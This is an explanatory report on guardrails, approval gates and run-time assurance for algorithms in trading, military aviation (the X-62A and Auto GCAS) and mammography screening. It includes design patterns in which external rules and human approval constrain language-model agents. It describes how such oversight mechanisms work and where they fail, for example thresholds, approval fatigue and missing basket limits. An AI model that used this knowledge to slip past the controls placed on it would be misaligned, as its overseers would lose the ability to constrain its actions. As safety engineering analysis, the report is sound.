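# Guardrails and gates: limiting what AI systems may do in high-stakes operational decisions

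## What guardrails and gates are

Guardrails and gates are two ways of limiting what an algorithm may do in work where mistakes have serious consequences. A guardrail is a fixed limit on the actions or recommendations the algorithm can produce, and software enforces it automatically. A gate is a point where an output waits until it passes a test or an authorized person approves it. Aircraft, hospitals, driverless taxis, coding tools, weapons and banks have versions of both, under many names. During a trading error at Citigroup in May 2022, a single order triggered both.

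### Citigroup's order of 2 May 2022

A trader at Citigroup Global Markets, the bank's London trading arm, wanted to sell $58m of European shares that morning. The order form had one field for the value of the sale and another for the number of units of a share index. The trader typed 58 million into the units field. At roughly $7,684 a unit, the order came to $444bn, spread over 349 stocks in 13 countries. Two UK regulators later reconstructed what happened next and fined the firm a combined £61.6m. They were the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which oversees conduct in financial markets, and the Prudential Regulation Authority, which oversees the soundness of banks and large investment firms.

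According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), the trader checked the size of the order before sending it. The field the trader looked at multiplied the units by a price from an outside data feed. Because the feed had no data, the price defaulted to −1 and the field showed −58,000,000, the number the trader expected. Other fields on the same screen showed the true total.

The order system then compared the basket with two sets of limits. Hard blocks, which no trader could override, cancelled any order for a single stock above $2bn or 200 million shares. Soft blocks produced a warning that the trader could dismiss. All 711 messages, of both kinds, appeared in one pop-up window that showed only 18 lines unless the trader scrolled down. Hard blocks produced 65 of the messages and soft blocks the rest (Prudential Regulation Authority, *Final Notice*, 2024). The trader could either cancel everything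 or override the soft warnings, and chose to override them without reading to the end. A second window then showed the value of the remaining orders, about $196bn, and the trader clicked "OK".

| What happened | Stock orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Trader intended to sell | – | $58m |
| Trader created by mistake | 349 | $444bn |
| Hard blocks cancelled | 58 | $248bn |
| Trader confirmed | 291 | $196bn |
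| Execution system refused | 7 | $7bn |
| Trading algorithm received | 284 | $189bn |
| Controls suspended during trading | 242 | $163bn |
| Firm sold before the trader cancelled | 283, in part | $1.4bn |

The execution system refused seven orders because data were missing or markets had closed for the holiday, bringing the FCA's total for orders blocked before trading to $255bn. The algorithm began selling the rest in small slices, which limited the amount that reached the market. Even so, an index of European shares fell just over 4% within five minutes, and Citigroup lost $48m. The trader noticed the mistake at 09:07 in a separate system that showed the desk's risk, and cancelled the order three minutes later. Nobody else had raised the alarm. A desk covering for absent colleagues received 284 alerts about oversized orders and escalated none of them. A second monitoring team used software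 that had filtered out 226 of 234 suspension alerts, and the team sent its email 20 minutes after the cancellation.

The controls were conventional software that compared numbers with thresholds, not AI, but the incident is a useful first example because the same mistaken order met both a guardrail and a gate within one minute. The hard blocks were guardrails and stopped every order they covered. The two pop-up windows were gates, and all of the $196bn that reached them went through.

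The guardrail was also incomplete. Citigroup's London system had a hard limit on each stock but none on the basket as a whole, so 291 orders averaging about $670m apiece passed one by one. The bank's New York desk had used a basket limit since May 2013, and by 2022 it was $4bn. The FCA found that if London had used one, the system would have cancelled the whole basket and no shares would have traded. Citigroup added a basket limit in London eleven days after the incident and cut the single-stock limit from $2bn to $250m.

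### The terms

An algorithm's *action range* is the set of actions or recommendations open to it at a given moment. A guardrail narrows that set. The limit can vary with conditions, as long as someone sets the rule beforehand. In a guide to safety arguments for autonomous systems, written under contract to the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) give the example of a vehicle whose maximum speed drops in bad weather.

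A system's *validated limits* are the range of inputs and conditions in which somebody has tested its performance and accepted the results. An *input check* automatically tests whether an input lies inside that range. The simplest example in Bloomfield and colleagues is a photocell that detects when a drone is flying in poor light. An *out-of-distribution input* differs in kind or frequency from the data on which developers trained and tested the system. Such an input is harder to detect when no single sensor reading shows the difference. Statistical methods exist for these harder cases, but they also have limits.

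Input checks and guardrails catch different faults. A guardrail applies to the algorithm's output, so it can miss a recommendation that is within the permitted range but based on inputs that nobody ever tested. If the algorithm makes an absurd recommendation from an ordinary input, an input check won't catch it.

The *fallback* is what happens after a guardrail stops an action. Bloomfield and colleagues list four kinds for vehicles: briefly correct the course, continue with reduced speed or capability, halt temporarily in a safe state, or abort altogether. For Citigroup's hard blocks, the fallback was to cancel the order, which had little downside because an unsent order does no harm. When doing nothing is dangerous, as it can be for a vehicle in traffic or a patient awaiting a drug, how strict a guardrail can be depends on how good the fallback is.

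A *decision support system* analyzes information and recommends options, but a person formally decides. It has a built-in gate because nothing happens until the person agrees. The Citigroup trader also formally decided, so requiring a person's decision doesn't ensure that they look carefully before agreeing.

Usage in the field is looser than this. *The SMART+ Framework for AI Systems* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) uses "guardrails" for technical, procedural and ethical boundaries of every sort, including restrictions on training data, anomaly detection and human oversight. In the narrower terms, anomaly detection on inputs is an input check, and a person who must approve an output is a gate. The narrower terms are useful because the mechanisms fail for different reasons. A guardrail fails when someone chose the wrong threshold or left out a quantity that needed one, while a gate with a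 person in it also fails when that person lacks the time, information or inclination to refuse.

### Approval before deployment

Gates act on individual outputs while a system is running. Organizations also use approval stages before deployment to decide whether a system or a new version of it may go into use. Kandikatla and Radeljić, who write mainly with clinical research in mind, recommend a formal release authorization backed by independent validation and a plan for returning to the previous version. One such decision covers thousands of later outputs. It is also the natural time to write down the system's validated limits, because input checks need those limits to test against.

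Neither can replace the other, although the two are easy to confuse in an organization chart because both involve a signature. A release test can't foresee every order a trader will mistype, and a trader looking at a pop-up window has no way to discover that a whole category of limit is missing. Citigroup also had a weakness at the earlier stage. The Prudential Regulation Authority found that the firm tested its trading algorithms system by system and never followed a trade across several systems. In the regulator's view, tests of the whole path could have identified gaps in the controls and would have helped the firm understand how an erroneous trade moves between systems and on to an exchange.

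Approvals also go out of date. One of Citigroup's controls suspended trading in a stock once its price had moved a set percentage from its level when the order arrived. In March 2020, when the pandemic made prices jump, staff raised that setting from 5% to 15%. Nobody reviewed it again until after the incident, more than two years later.

### Limits outside the model and instructions to it

A developer can tell a language model in its prompt not to issue refunds above $500, and a capable model will usually comply. The developer can also have a separate program check every refund the model proposes and reject those above $500. In this report, only the separate program counts as a guardrail, because the instruction makes the model less likely to propose a larger refund but doesn't narrow the range of actions it can take.

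Handschuh, Wiegand and Raichle (2026), in *Hybrid AI Patterns*, call the external arrangement "Model Proposes, Rules Dispose". The model proposes an action. A rule then allows it, refuses it with a reason, or narrows what the model may propose, and the surrounding program carries out only what the rule allows. In their demonstration, a model has to tell an applicant which documents a master's degree requires. The prompt lists three actions: look up the requirements, send the applicant an admission offer, or finish. The rules allow only the look-up and the finish. If the model proposes an offer, the program refuses, passes the reason back and lets the model try again, with a limit of four steps. The program also treats the model's claim to have finished as a proposal, which the rules allow only if a look-up has succeeded.

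Handschuh and colleagues acknowledge that they have no measurement isolating the effect of moving rules out of the prompt. They did test a related design in which rules choose each question in an interview, while models phrase the question and judge the answer. On invented intake protocols of 4 to 96 questions, this combined design reached the correct decision in all 770 runs. A model applying the same rules by itself was correct in 39 of 60 runs at 64 questions and 31 of 60 at 96, and 45 of its 50 errors were on the unsafe side. In simulated telephone triage, the model alone initially did better, with 274 correct decisions out of 280 against 243 for the combined design. After the researchers corrected a single fault in the component that judged callers' answers, the combined design's score rose to 278.

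The triage result shows how much external rules can guarantee. A program that enforces a $500 refund limit will apply it every time, but it will use whatever figure it receives, even if a model has misread that figure. It also doesn't check whether a refund within the limit is justified, so it would allow a $499 refund to someone who is owed nothing.

Bloomfield and colleagues draw two further design rules from the same concern. First, a guard needs more assurance than the learned component it watches, so in their example they keep machine learning out of the guards and build the recovery functions from conventional software. Second, a guard should not depend on the same inputs as the component it guards, since one fault could then disable both. The Citigroup incident illustrates the second rule. Missing market data produced the misleading −58,000,000 on the trader's screen. It also affected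 the most useful of the 711 warnings, a soft limit of $100m on the whole basket, which should have displayed the total but instead reported that it could not be found.

### A fixed limit as a formula

For a quantity such as a price, dose or speed, a guardrail can be a single line of arithmetic:

output = min(max(x, lower), upper)

Here x is the algorithm's recommendation. The inner step raises anything below the lower limit to that limit, and the outer step lowers anything above the upper limit to that limit. This operation, which engineers call clipping, leaves a recommendation between the two limits unchanged.

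*Algorithmic Decision-Making Safeguarded by Human Knowledge* (Chen, Hu and Li, 2022) analyzes such limits with the example of a filling station. Pricing software recommends how much to charge above cost, and the manager requires the markup to stay between $0.10 and $0.30 a liter. If the software recommends $0.45, the limit lowers the markup to $0.30. If the most profitable markup was $0.25, the limit cuts the error from $0.20 to $0.05. But if demand had risen and the best markup was $0.40, the limit doubles the error from $0.05 to $0.10. In this example, the limit brings the markup closer to the best one whenever the best markup is below $0.375, the midpoint between the limit and the recommendation.

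The general result is similar. If losses never shrink as a decision moves further from the best one, a limit whose range always contains the best decision can't make matters worse, because every clipped recommendation moves toward the best decision or lands on it. A limit can increase losses when the best decision lies outside its range. Setting the limits very wide would avoid this, but a limit that never takes effect gives no protection, and Citigroup's limit of $2bn per stock was nearly that wide.

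Whether a limit helps also depends on how good the algorithm is. Chen and colleagues analyze a forecaster who averages past observations. Suppose the observations have a standard deviation of 10 around the true value, and the manager sets a fixed cap slightly too low. With 50 observations, the cap is certain to improve the average forecast if it is no more than 1 unit below the true value, and certain to worsen it if it is about 1.4 units or more below. With 5,000 observations, those figures shrink to 0.1 and 0.14. The more the algorithm has learned, the more accurate a human limit must be to help, and human rules of thumb don't improve at that rate. Chen and colleagues conclude that a fixed human limit usually brings no benefit when the algorithm keeps getting closer to the best decision as data accumulate.

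That conclusion needs an algorithm whose errors really do shrink. They identify three situations where more data does not rescue it:

- The algorithm lacks knowledge that people have. Pricing software with no view of the station across the road learns demand as if its own station were alone in the market. When the two stations' past prices have moved together, it drifts toward a price that is too high, and a manager who simply matches a cheaper rival can do better.
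- The algorithm assumes the wrong kind of relationship, for instance that demand falls in a straight line as price rises. Keeping the price near the levels that earned the most in the past limits the damage.
- Reporting or measurement errors have contaminated the data. A limit that takes no notice of individual data points is hard to mislead with bad ones.

These mathematical results were proved for linear regression, a far simpler method than those behind most current AI systems. The conditions carry over to such systems more easily than the exact thresholds do. A system working outside its validated limits is likely to be in at least one of these situations, and its good record within those limits is then a poor reason to relax the guardrail.

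Clipping isn't always the right form of guardrail. If Citigroup's London desk had used a $4bn basket limit that clipped the order instead of cancelling it, the bank would have tried to sell $4bn of shares, about 69 times what the trader wanted. Clipping makes sense when an extreme recommendation is a reasonable one that overshot. When the extreme value is more likely the result of a broken input, there is no reason to trust the nearest permitted value either, and it is safer to block the output and use the fallback. Clipping also isn't possible for choices with no natural order, such as which of several actions to take.

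Any threshold leads to two kinds of mistake. A *false stop* is a sound output that a guardrail or gate blocks or delays, and a *missed case* is a faulty output that it lets through. For a given check, moving the threshold reduces one kind of mistake but increases the other. Raising the threshold of Citigroup's price control from 5% to 15% in a volatile market meant fewer interruptions to ordinary trades. But on 2 May 2022 the control suspended only eight orders, worth $2.4bn, and the FCA found that it would have suspended more at 5%. Bloomfield and colleagues warn of the opposite problem, that overzealous guards can themselves lead to unsafe behavior in the wider system, and that recovery actions which trigger too often reduce confidence in its stability.

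### When a review is worth its cost

A gate with a person in it costs money and time on every case, including the great majority where the output was fine. Review is worthwhile if

(error rate without review − error rate with review) × loss per error > cost of review and delay

with the cost counted per case. Suppose an algorithm errs in 2% of cases, a reviewer brings that down to 0.5%, each error costs 1,000 and each review costs 5. The reviewer prevents 1.5 errors per hundred cases, which is worth 15 per case. Since 15 exceeds 5, the gate pays for itself.

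If the reviewer instead approves almost everything and lowers the error rate only to 1.9%, the benefit falls to 1 per case, well below the cost of 5. This can happen even though the same person signs the same form at the same point. With these figures, a reviewer has to remove at least a quarter of the errors for the gate to break even. A reviewer who lowers the rate only to 1.9% would be worthwhile only if each error cost more than 5,000.

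Applying the rule requires knowing how the reviewer affects errors, and having a reviewer in place is no evidence of that effect. An organization can measure it, for example by slipping known faulty cases into the queue and counting how many the reviewer catches. The error rate with review should also include sound outputs that the reviewer changed for the worse. The cost term has to include the cost of delay, which in some operations far exceeds the reviewer's wages.

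*Gate capacity* is the number of cases reviewers can examine properly in a given time. When more cases arrive, either the queue grows or reviewers spend less time on each case, which moves the error rate back toward what it would be without review. The Citigroup pop-up appeared at 08:56, and the first orders entered the execution system at 08:56:40. The trader therefore spent at most 40 seconds on two windows, one of which held about 40 screenfuls of warnings. No one could have read the warnings in that time. The trader could have taken longer, but the system did not require it.

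A gate can make better use of limited capacity by putting the most serious cases first. In May 2018 a London desk at Citigroup lost $2.7m after an exchange rejected a matched pair of large orders, a purchase and a sale, and staff resubmitted part of the purchase without the sale. According to the Prudential Regulation Authority, the monitoring tool listed its alerts in sequence, regardless of the sums involved, and the firm's own review then called for ranking them by value.

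*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking. Citigroup's trader is only a partial example, because the machine also issued hundreds of warnings. But the trader relied on a single displayed figure because it matched expectations, although other fields on the same screen showed the correct totals.

### Deny, allow, ask a person

Under the rule for review, some cases are worth reviewing and others are not, so it makes little sense to send everything through the same gate. If the loss per error in the example drops from 1,000 to 100, the good reviewer's benefit becomes 1.5 per case, which no longer justifies a review that costs 5. At the other extreme, some outputs are so dangerous that a hurried approval should not be able to release them.

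Huang and Zhou (2026), in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, turn this into a procedure for AI agents, meaning language models that act through software tools. The procedure first checks every proposed action against deny rules, which have absolute priority. Allow rules then let low-risk actions through, and a person decides on the rest. The sorting depends on whether someone can undo the action and how much damage it would do if it were wrong. Low-risk actions skip human review to avoid what Huang and Zhou call approval fatigue, a familiar complaint about coding tools in which users who see too many requests begin to approve them by reflex.

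In this scheme the deny rules are guardrails and the question to a person is a gate. The deny rules have to come first, because otherwise a careless approval could release something they are meant to prevent. Citigroup's repaired thresholds for whole baskets happen to fit this pattern. A basket below $100m, like the $58m sale the trader intended, raises no basket-level warning. Between $100m and $4bn a person has to respond to a warning, and above $4bn the system cancels the basket.

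It matters who is asked to approve an action. On 2 May 2022 it was the trader who had mistyped the order and had already checked it and been satisfied. After the loss in 2018, Citigroup had chosen a stronger gate for a different risk by barring traders from submitting orders without a price limit unless a senior desk head approved in advance. A second person may not check the order carefully, but at least they have not just made the mistake themselves.

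Huang and Zhou note that safe actions get stuck if the categories are too coarse, and that the categories become a burden to maintain if they are too fine. However single actions are sorted, several that are each harmless can do serious damage together. Each of Citigroup's 291 confirmed orders, for example, was within the hard limit for a single stock. Huang and Zhou propose nesting limits inside one another, with caps on totals around the limits on individual steps.

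## Aircraft flown by learned software: the X-62A tests

A person can review a trading order before it is sent, but nobody can approve each command from software that flies a fighter, because the commands are continuous and the aircraft can't stop to wait. Limits on such software must therefore work automatically. Engineers often build them using *run-time assurance*, in which a simple program monitors a more capable but less trusted controller and overrides it when necessary. F-16s have carried one such system since 2014 to stop pilots from flying into the ground. Since December 2022, the US Air Force has also used machine-learned software to fly a test aircraft, the X-62A, within an older set of automatic limits.

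### How run-time assurance works

Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, split a control system into two parts. A primary controller, which can be a person or a neural network, pursues the mission. A separate mechanism passes its commands through unchanged unless one of them would make the system unsafe. In the simplest version, four things happen at every control step:

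1. The primary controller proposes a command.
2. A monitor predicts the state of the aircraft after one step under that command.
3. The monitor checks whether a backup controller could still keep the aircraft safe from there.
4. If it could, the command goes through. If not, the backup controller takes over.

The backup controller performs a narrow task, such as leveling the wings and climbing, so it is much easier to verify than software that has to win a dogfight.

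"Safe" means more here than "within the limits at this moment". Hobbs and colleagues call the states that satisfy the limits now the *constraint set*. The *safe set* is smaller and contains only the states from which the system can go on satisfying the limits indefinitely. A car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 mph hasn't hit anything, so it is in the constraint set. It can't stop in time, so it is outside the safe set. For a car heading straight at a wall, the safe set is every combination of speed and distance for which

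v² ≤ 2ad

where v is the speed, d the distance to the wall and a the strongest possible braking. If the brakes can slow the car by 8 meters per second every second, a car two feet from the wall is safe only below about 7 mph.

*A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) writes the switching condition as a choice between two commands:

- actual command = proposed command, if the predicted next state is in the safe set
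- actual command = backup command, otherwise

To switch early enough, the monitor has to look ahead to its next check. At 20 meters per second, the same car needs 25 meters to stop, so the backup can't avoid the wall if it takes over any closer than that. If the monitor checks ten times a second, the car covers another 2 meters before the next check, so braking has to begin with at least 27 meters left, plus a margin for slow brakes and small sensor errors.

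Aircraft are harder to safeguard because they can't stop in flight, so a recovery has to end in a maneuver the aircraft can sustain, such as circling at a constant height. Computing every safe state in advance is often impractical for a system this complex, so the monitor can instead simulate the recovery at each step and check that it stays within the limits. The simulation may become less accurate the longer the recovery takes.

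Hobbs and colleagues note that the guarantee fails if the real aircraft differs significantly from the mathematical model. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) adds that the backup controller and the switching software must both run correctly in every control cycle, because the original design protects only against faults in the primary controller.

### Learned pilots on the X-62A

The X-62A, or VISTA, is a modified two-seat F-16 at Edwards Air Force Base in California. It can imitate the handling of other aircraft, and the Air Force Test Pilot School has used it for more than two decades. In early December 2022, developers working for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, loaded learned agents into the aircraft and flew them several times over several days (DARPA, *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight*, 2023). In 2023, the X-62A flew practice dogfights against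 human-piloted F-16s. DARPA's *ACE Program Achieves World First for AI in Aerospace* (2024) describes these as the first such tests in the air.

| Date | Who or what was flying | Task | Published count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dec 2022 – Sept 2023 | Learned agents | Maneuvers and practice dogfights | 21 flights |
| 3 May 2024 | Learned agents | Parts of a dogfight against a simulated threat | 1 flight |
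| 9–20 Sept 2024 | Human pilot with an automatic safety filter | Trying to break g-force, altitude and boundary limits | 5 flights, 14 test points |
| 2025 | Learned agents | Evading missiles | Over 100 test points |
| Announced Aug 2026 | AI agent | Intercepting a live target with an infrared sensor | 8 flights, 27 intercepts |

The count of 21 flights comes from Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet* (2024), but according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*, all 21 took place before the dogfights, which would make the total higher.

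Learned controllers can fly this aircraft through a few high-level quantities. In *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024), a simulation study, a neural network flew a model of the X-62A by commanding throttle, roll rate and load factor (the g-force on the aircraft). In the September 2024 flights, lower-level software on the real aircraft worked out how far to move the elevator, ailerons and rudder.

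Col. James Valpiani, commandant of the Test Pilot School, told reporters that the team moved the dogfighting agents to live engagements only once simulations showed that they were routinely safe. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the earlier simulations had no rule against overloading the airframe, so an agent could have won with a turn that would break a real aircraft. The team added structural limits before flying. In the air, the agents started with defensive maneuvers and worked up to head-on engagements. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) gives the closest approach as 2,000 feet at 1,200 mph. If 1,200 mph was their closing speed, the aircraft were just over a second apart.

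The main guardrail during flight was a system of "safety trips" that dates from the late 1990s. The Air Current reports that the system monitors more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches one, a trip disengages the experimental controller, stabilizes the aircraft and gives control to a safety pilot. Stabilizing first gives the pilot time to understand the situation. But this fallback needs a pilot on board, and the Air Force wants to use what it learns from these tests for more than a thousand Collaborative Combat Aircraft, which are uncrewed.

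### What the flights measured

During the 21 flights, two pilots sat in the cockpit to monitor the systems and switch between agents. Defense News reported that they never had to take over. Kohler writes that safety pilots could disengage the AI independently and did not use the safety switch during the dogfights. In May 2024, Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall flew in the aircraft with a safety pilot, and FlightGlobal quotes the Air Force as saying that the controls "remained untouched" by both.

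These statements cover only what people did. A safety trip would also have ended an agent's control without anyone touching the switch, and Kohler does not report how many trips occurred. The absence of pilot takeovers therefore does not show how often the guardrail acted.

Twenty-one flights are also too few to establish a low failure rate. If an average of one flight in eight needed a takeover, a run of 21 flights without one would still happen about 6% of the time. This calculation assumes repeated trials of the same software, but the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical code over the course of the flights.

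Officials made broader claims about the flights. Kohler's article, an Air Force release, says the dogfights proved that non-deterministic AI can be safe in aerospace. DefenseScoop (2024) quotes Kendall as saying the team had complied with "American norms for safe and ethical use of autonomous technology". Lt. Col. Ryan Hefron, who managed the program for DARPA, told reporters the purpose was to show that the team could test the agents safely in a dangerous setting. The flights support Hefron's narrower statement. Hefron withheld the dogfight results as classified, so there is no public record of how well the agents fought.

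The September 2024 flights provide more detailed measurements, although a person was flying. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested a filter that blends two commands instead of switching abruptly between them:

actual command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command

The weight λ depends on how much safety margin would remain if the aircraft immediately began its backup maneuver, a level 180-degree turn. With plenty of margin, λ is close to 0 and the pilot has full control. It rises smoothly to 1 as the margin disappears. Test pilots tried to break the limits. In one test, the filter kept the aircraft between an 18,700-foot floor and a 22,700-foot ceiling while the pilot tried to fly through both.

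In another test, the pilot pulled hard for much more than the 4 g limit, and the filter clipped the command. In the mathematical model, which treats the aircraft as a point and ignores wind, clipping guarantees that the g-force stays within the limit. On the real aircraft, the measured g-force overshot by fractions of a g. Singletary and colleagues still count all 14 test points as successes, and the overshoot did no harm on a fighter that can turn at nearly 9 g. But even with a sound proof, a guardrail set at an airframe's true breaking point would need some margin.

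Later tests put learned agents back in control. Late in 2025, while the pilot did nothing, an agent flew an evasive maneuver in response to a missile warning that Defense One (2026) notes was simulated. According to Aerospace America, the project, called Have Remy, aimed to train agents in simplified, randomized simulations and see whether their skills carried over to real flight. Lockheed Martin's *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit* claims "robust" transfer. Tests with simulated threats can measure how the agent flies, but not whether it would survive a real missile.

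*Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) objected that the X-62A lacked real sensors, contested environments and uncooperative adversaries. The tests announced in August 2026 answered the objection about sensors. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) says an agent used targeting information from an operational sensor, which The Aviationist's *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (2026) identifies as an infrared search-and-track pod. A live sensor also introduces new sources of input error, and limits on altitude and g-force don't check whether the agent is following the right aircraft.

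### The F-16's automatic recovery

The best example of a guardrail with years of operational use is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which protects human pilots by taking control of an F-16 that is about to hit the ground. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, flying an undamaged aircraft into the ground accounted for 75% of F-16 pilot deaths.

The system combines the aircraft's position and performance with a stored terrain map. It projects the path of one fixed recovery, a roll to wings-level and a 5 g pull, and starts that recovery when the path would reach a safety buffer above the terrain. It gives control back once the aircraft will clear the ground. Pilots already knew the maneuver from training, and Hobbs and colleagues report that this familiarity helped pilots accept the system.

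In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g. The aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An instructor in another aircraft saw the dive and called three times over the radio for the student to recover, but had no control over the student's aircraft. Auto GCAS began the recovery at about the time of the third call, and the aircraft pulled out less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

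An automatic pull-up can be dangerous, and pilots who dislike the system can switch it off. The developers therefore ranked doing no harm first, not interfering second, and preventing collisions third. The recovery must not start during landing or aerial refueling, at very low speed, at an excessive nose-up angle to the airflow, or when a supporting subsystem has failed. Each exclusion prevents some false activations but also means the system will miss some real collision threats.

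In 1995, researchers ran a study with pilots to decide when an intervention would be a nuisance. The pilots flew toward the ground at various speeds, dives and bank angles, and started a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable waiting. The developers measured the timing as *time available*, where zero means a recovery that just scrapes the ground. They used the pilots' choices to set a criterion of 1.5 seconds. An alert pilot would already have acted by then, so a recovery that starts with less time available shouldn't interrupt a pilot who is in control. The system has only those 1.5 seconds to start a recovery that is neither a nuisance nor too late, which is far too little time to request approval.

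The criterion mattered because pilots could easily lose trust in the system. One pilot told researchers that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to turn it off. Pilots can also choose a mode with smaller buffers for low flying, which reduces both interruptions and protection.

Air Combat Command reports that development testing, which ended in 2010, covered 103 flights and 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure. Published counts of pilots and aircraft saved differ slightly. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014. Lockheed Martin gives 13 pilots and 12 aircraft, and one of its executives repeated those figures as a minimum in JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system*. The laboratory's count is the latest from the government, but its page is undated and may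 predate the most recent save.

The laboratory also estimates that the system can prevent 98% of these crashes, though this is not a success rate in service. Air Combat Command cites a projection that each dollar spent would preserve $65 worth of aircraft. The US Navy is set to install the system on its Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*.

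### Certifying software that keeps changing

Hobbs and colleagues explain that in commercial aviation, a failure counts as "extremely improbable" if it happens about once in a billion flight hours. Flying a neural network and counting failures can't show that it meets this standard, because a hundred aircraft flying around the clock would need more than 1,100 years to accumulate a billion hours.

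Run-time assurance reduces the verification needed, because engineers can verify the monitor and the backup controller and leave the learned controller largely unverified. Hobbs and colleagues argue that this verification gets no harder as the learned controller grows more complex, and that engineers need not repeat it when they change that controller. Avoiding repeat verification is useful for the X-62A, whose teams sometimes loaded new agents from laptops beside the aircraft, or even after takeoff. Engineers would still have to repeat the verification if they changed the monitor, the backup controller or the model of the aircraft that both depend on.

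Hobbs and colleagues also warn that run-time assurance adds to confidence in the primary controller but can't replace it. A learned pilot that constantly ran into its limits might never crash, but it would spend its flights in recovery maneuvers.

Bloomfield and colleagues would keep machine learning out of the guards. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, relax that rule by checking the backup controller's commands during operation instead of verifying the controller in advance. In their model of groups of F-16s, aircraft controlled by neural networks provably avoided collisions even though the networks occasionally produced unsafe commands. This guarantee depends on the checking program and its model of how the aircraft move both being correct.

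Any such assurance also applies only under the specified conditions. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022), a hazard analysis for a planned flight test, covers only two aircraft flying in formation, with no adversary, in an altitude band that rules out hitting terrain, and in scenarios that the team had planned and simulated beforehand. A human pilot would fly to and from the test range. Combat would break most of these validated limits.

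### Whether aviation is an easy case

Aviation is to a large extent an easy case because engineers can define "unsafe" as an altitude or a distance. The altitude floor in the X-62A tests is a single subtraction, the aircraft's height minus the minimum, and Hobbs and colleagues express a safe distance between two aircraft just as briefly.

Those numbers were only the start of the work. Auto GCAS took nearly three decades of research, even though no one disputed the altitude of the ground. Its developers had to learn from pilots when a rescue becomes an interruption, and they also had to determine when a rescue would do harm. For example, pulling up is a good response to approaching terrain but would be dangerous just behind a refueling tanker.

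In aviation, physics predicts the next few seconds well, and there is a recovery maneuver that nearly always works. A monitor can therefore calculate the last safe moment to intervene and leave the pilot alone until then. When nobody can compute the harm from physics, as with a military recommendation, a guardrail can still forbid particular actions but cannot calculate a last safe moment. The X-62A faces a similar problem when it intercepts another aircraft, because an agent could respect every altitude, speed and g-force limit while pursuing an airliner.

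## Medical AI: deciding which cases need more human review

Nobody can write a formula that separates a harmless shadow from a small tumor on a mammogram, an X-ray used to screen for breast cancer. Screening programs therefore depend on human judgment rather than a fixed limit like an altitude floor. European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read every examination, which is a lot of work for a small gain. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, cites a meta-analysis in which the second reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women. Many countries are also short of breast radiologists. Lång and colleagues' trial in southwest Sweden, MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), tested whether AI could pick out the examinations that most needed a second reader.

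### How the score sent examinations to one or two radiologists

The AI system, Transpara, looks for suspicious areas in the images and gives the whole examination a risk score from 1 to 10. In the trial, each examination went through four steps:

1. The software scored it.
2. A score of 1 to 9 put it on a worklist for one radiologist, and a score of 10 put it on a worklist for two.
3. The radiologist read the images with the score in view. For scores of 8 to 10, the radiologist then read them again with the software's marks on suspicious areas.
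4. The radiologist cleared the woman, recalled her for further tests, or referred the case to a meeting where two radiologists decided together.

Only radiologists could recall a woman or clear her. At least one radiologist looked at each examination, and its score determined how many did.

The software came closest to making a decision when it flagged roughly the riskiest 1% of examinations. Radiologists had instructions to recall these women unless the finding was an obvious false positive. They recalled 189 of the 490 women flagged, and 136 of those recalled had cancer. The radiologists either judged the other 301 to be obvious false positives or followed the instruction loosely, but they clearly didn't approve the flags automatically.

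The software produced no score for 306 examinations (0.8% of the total), so these received the usual reading by two radiologists. That is easy in a program where radiologists already read every examination twice, but it would be harder in one that had cut its staff to match a lower workload.

### Cancers, false alarms and workload

After the images had been taken, a computer randomly assigned each examination either to this arrangement or to two radiologists working without AI. The women didn't know which group they were in, but the radiologists did. Lång and colleagues published a planned safety analysis of the first 80,033 women, who attended between April 2021 and July 2022. The ranges below are 95% confidence intervals, which indicate the uncertainty due to chance in each figure.

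| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analyzed | 39,996 | 40,024 |
| Cancers found | 244 | 203 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.1 (5.4–6.9) | 5.1 (4.4–5.8) |
| Women recalled | 861 | 817 |
| False-positive rate | 1.5% (1.4–1.7) | 1.5% (1.4–1.7) |
| Screen readings | 46,345 | 83,231 |

The researchers ran this analysis to check that using fewer readers had not caused a serious drop in detection. They could have halted the trial if the AI group's detection rate had fallen to 3 cancers per 1,000. The AI group's rate was 1.2 times the other group's (interval 1.0 to 1.5), a difference just short of statistical significance. The expert position paper *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports rates over the full trial of 6.4 per 1,000 in the AI group and 5.0 in the other group.

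The AI group had more cancers detected but about as many false alarms. Subtracting cancers from recalls leaves 617 women in the AI group and 614 in the other group who returned for tests and turned out not to have cancer. The AI group also needed 44.3% fewer readings. Nobody timed the radiologists, but Lång and colleagues estimate that at 50 examinations an hour, this reduction would save one radiologist 4.6 months of work.

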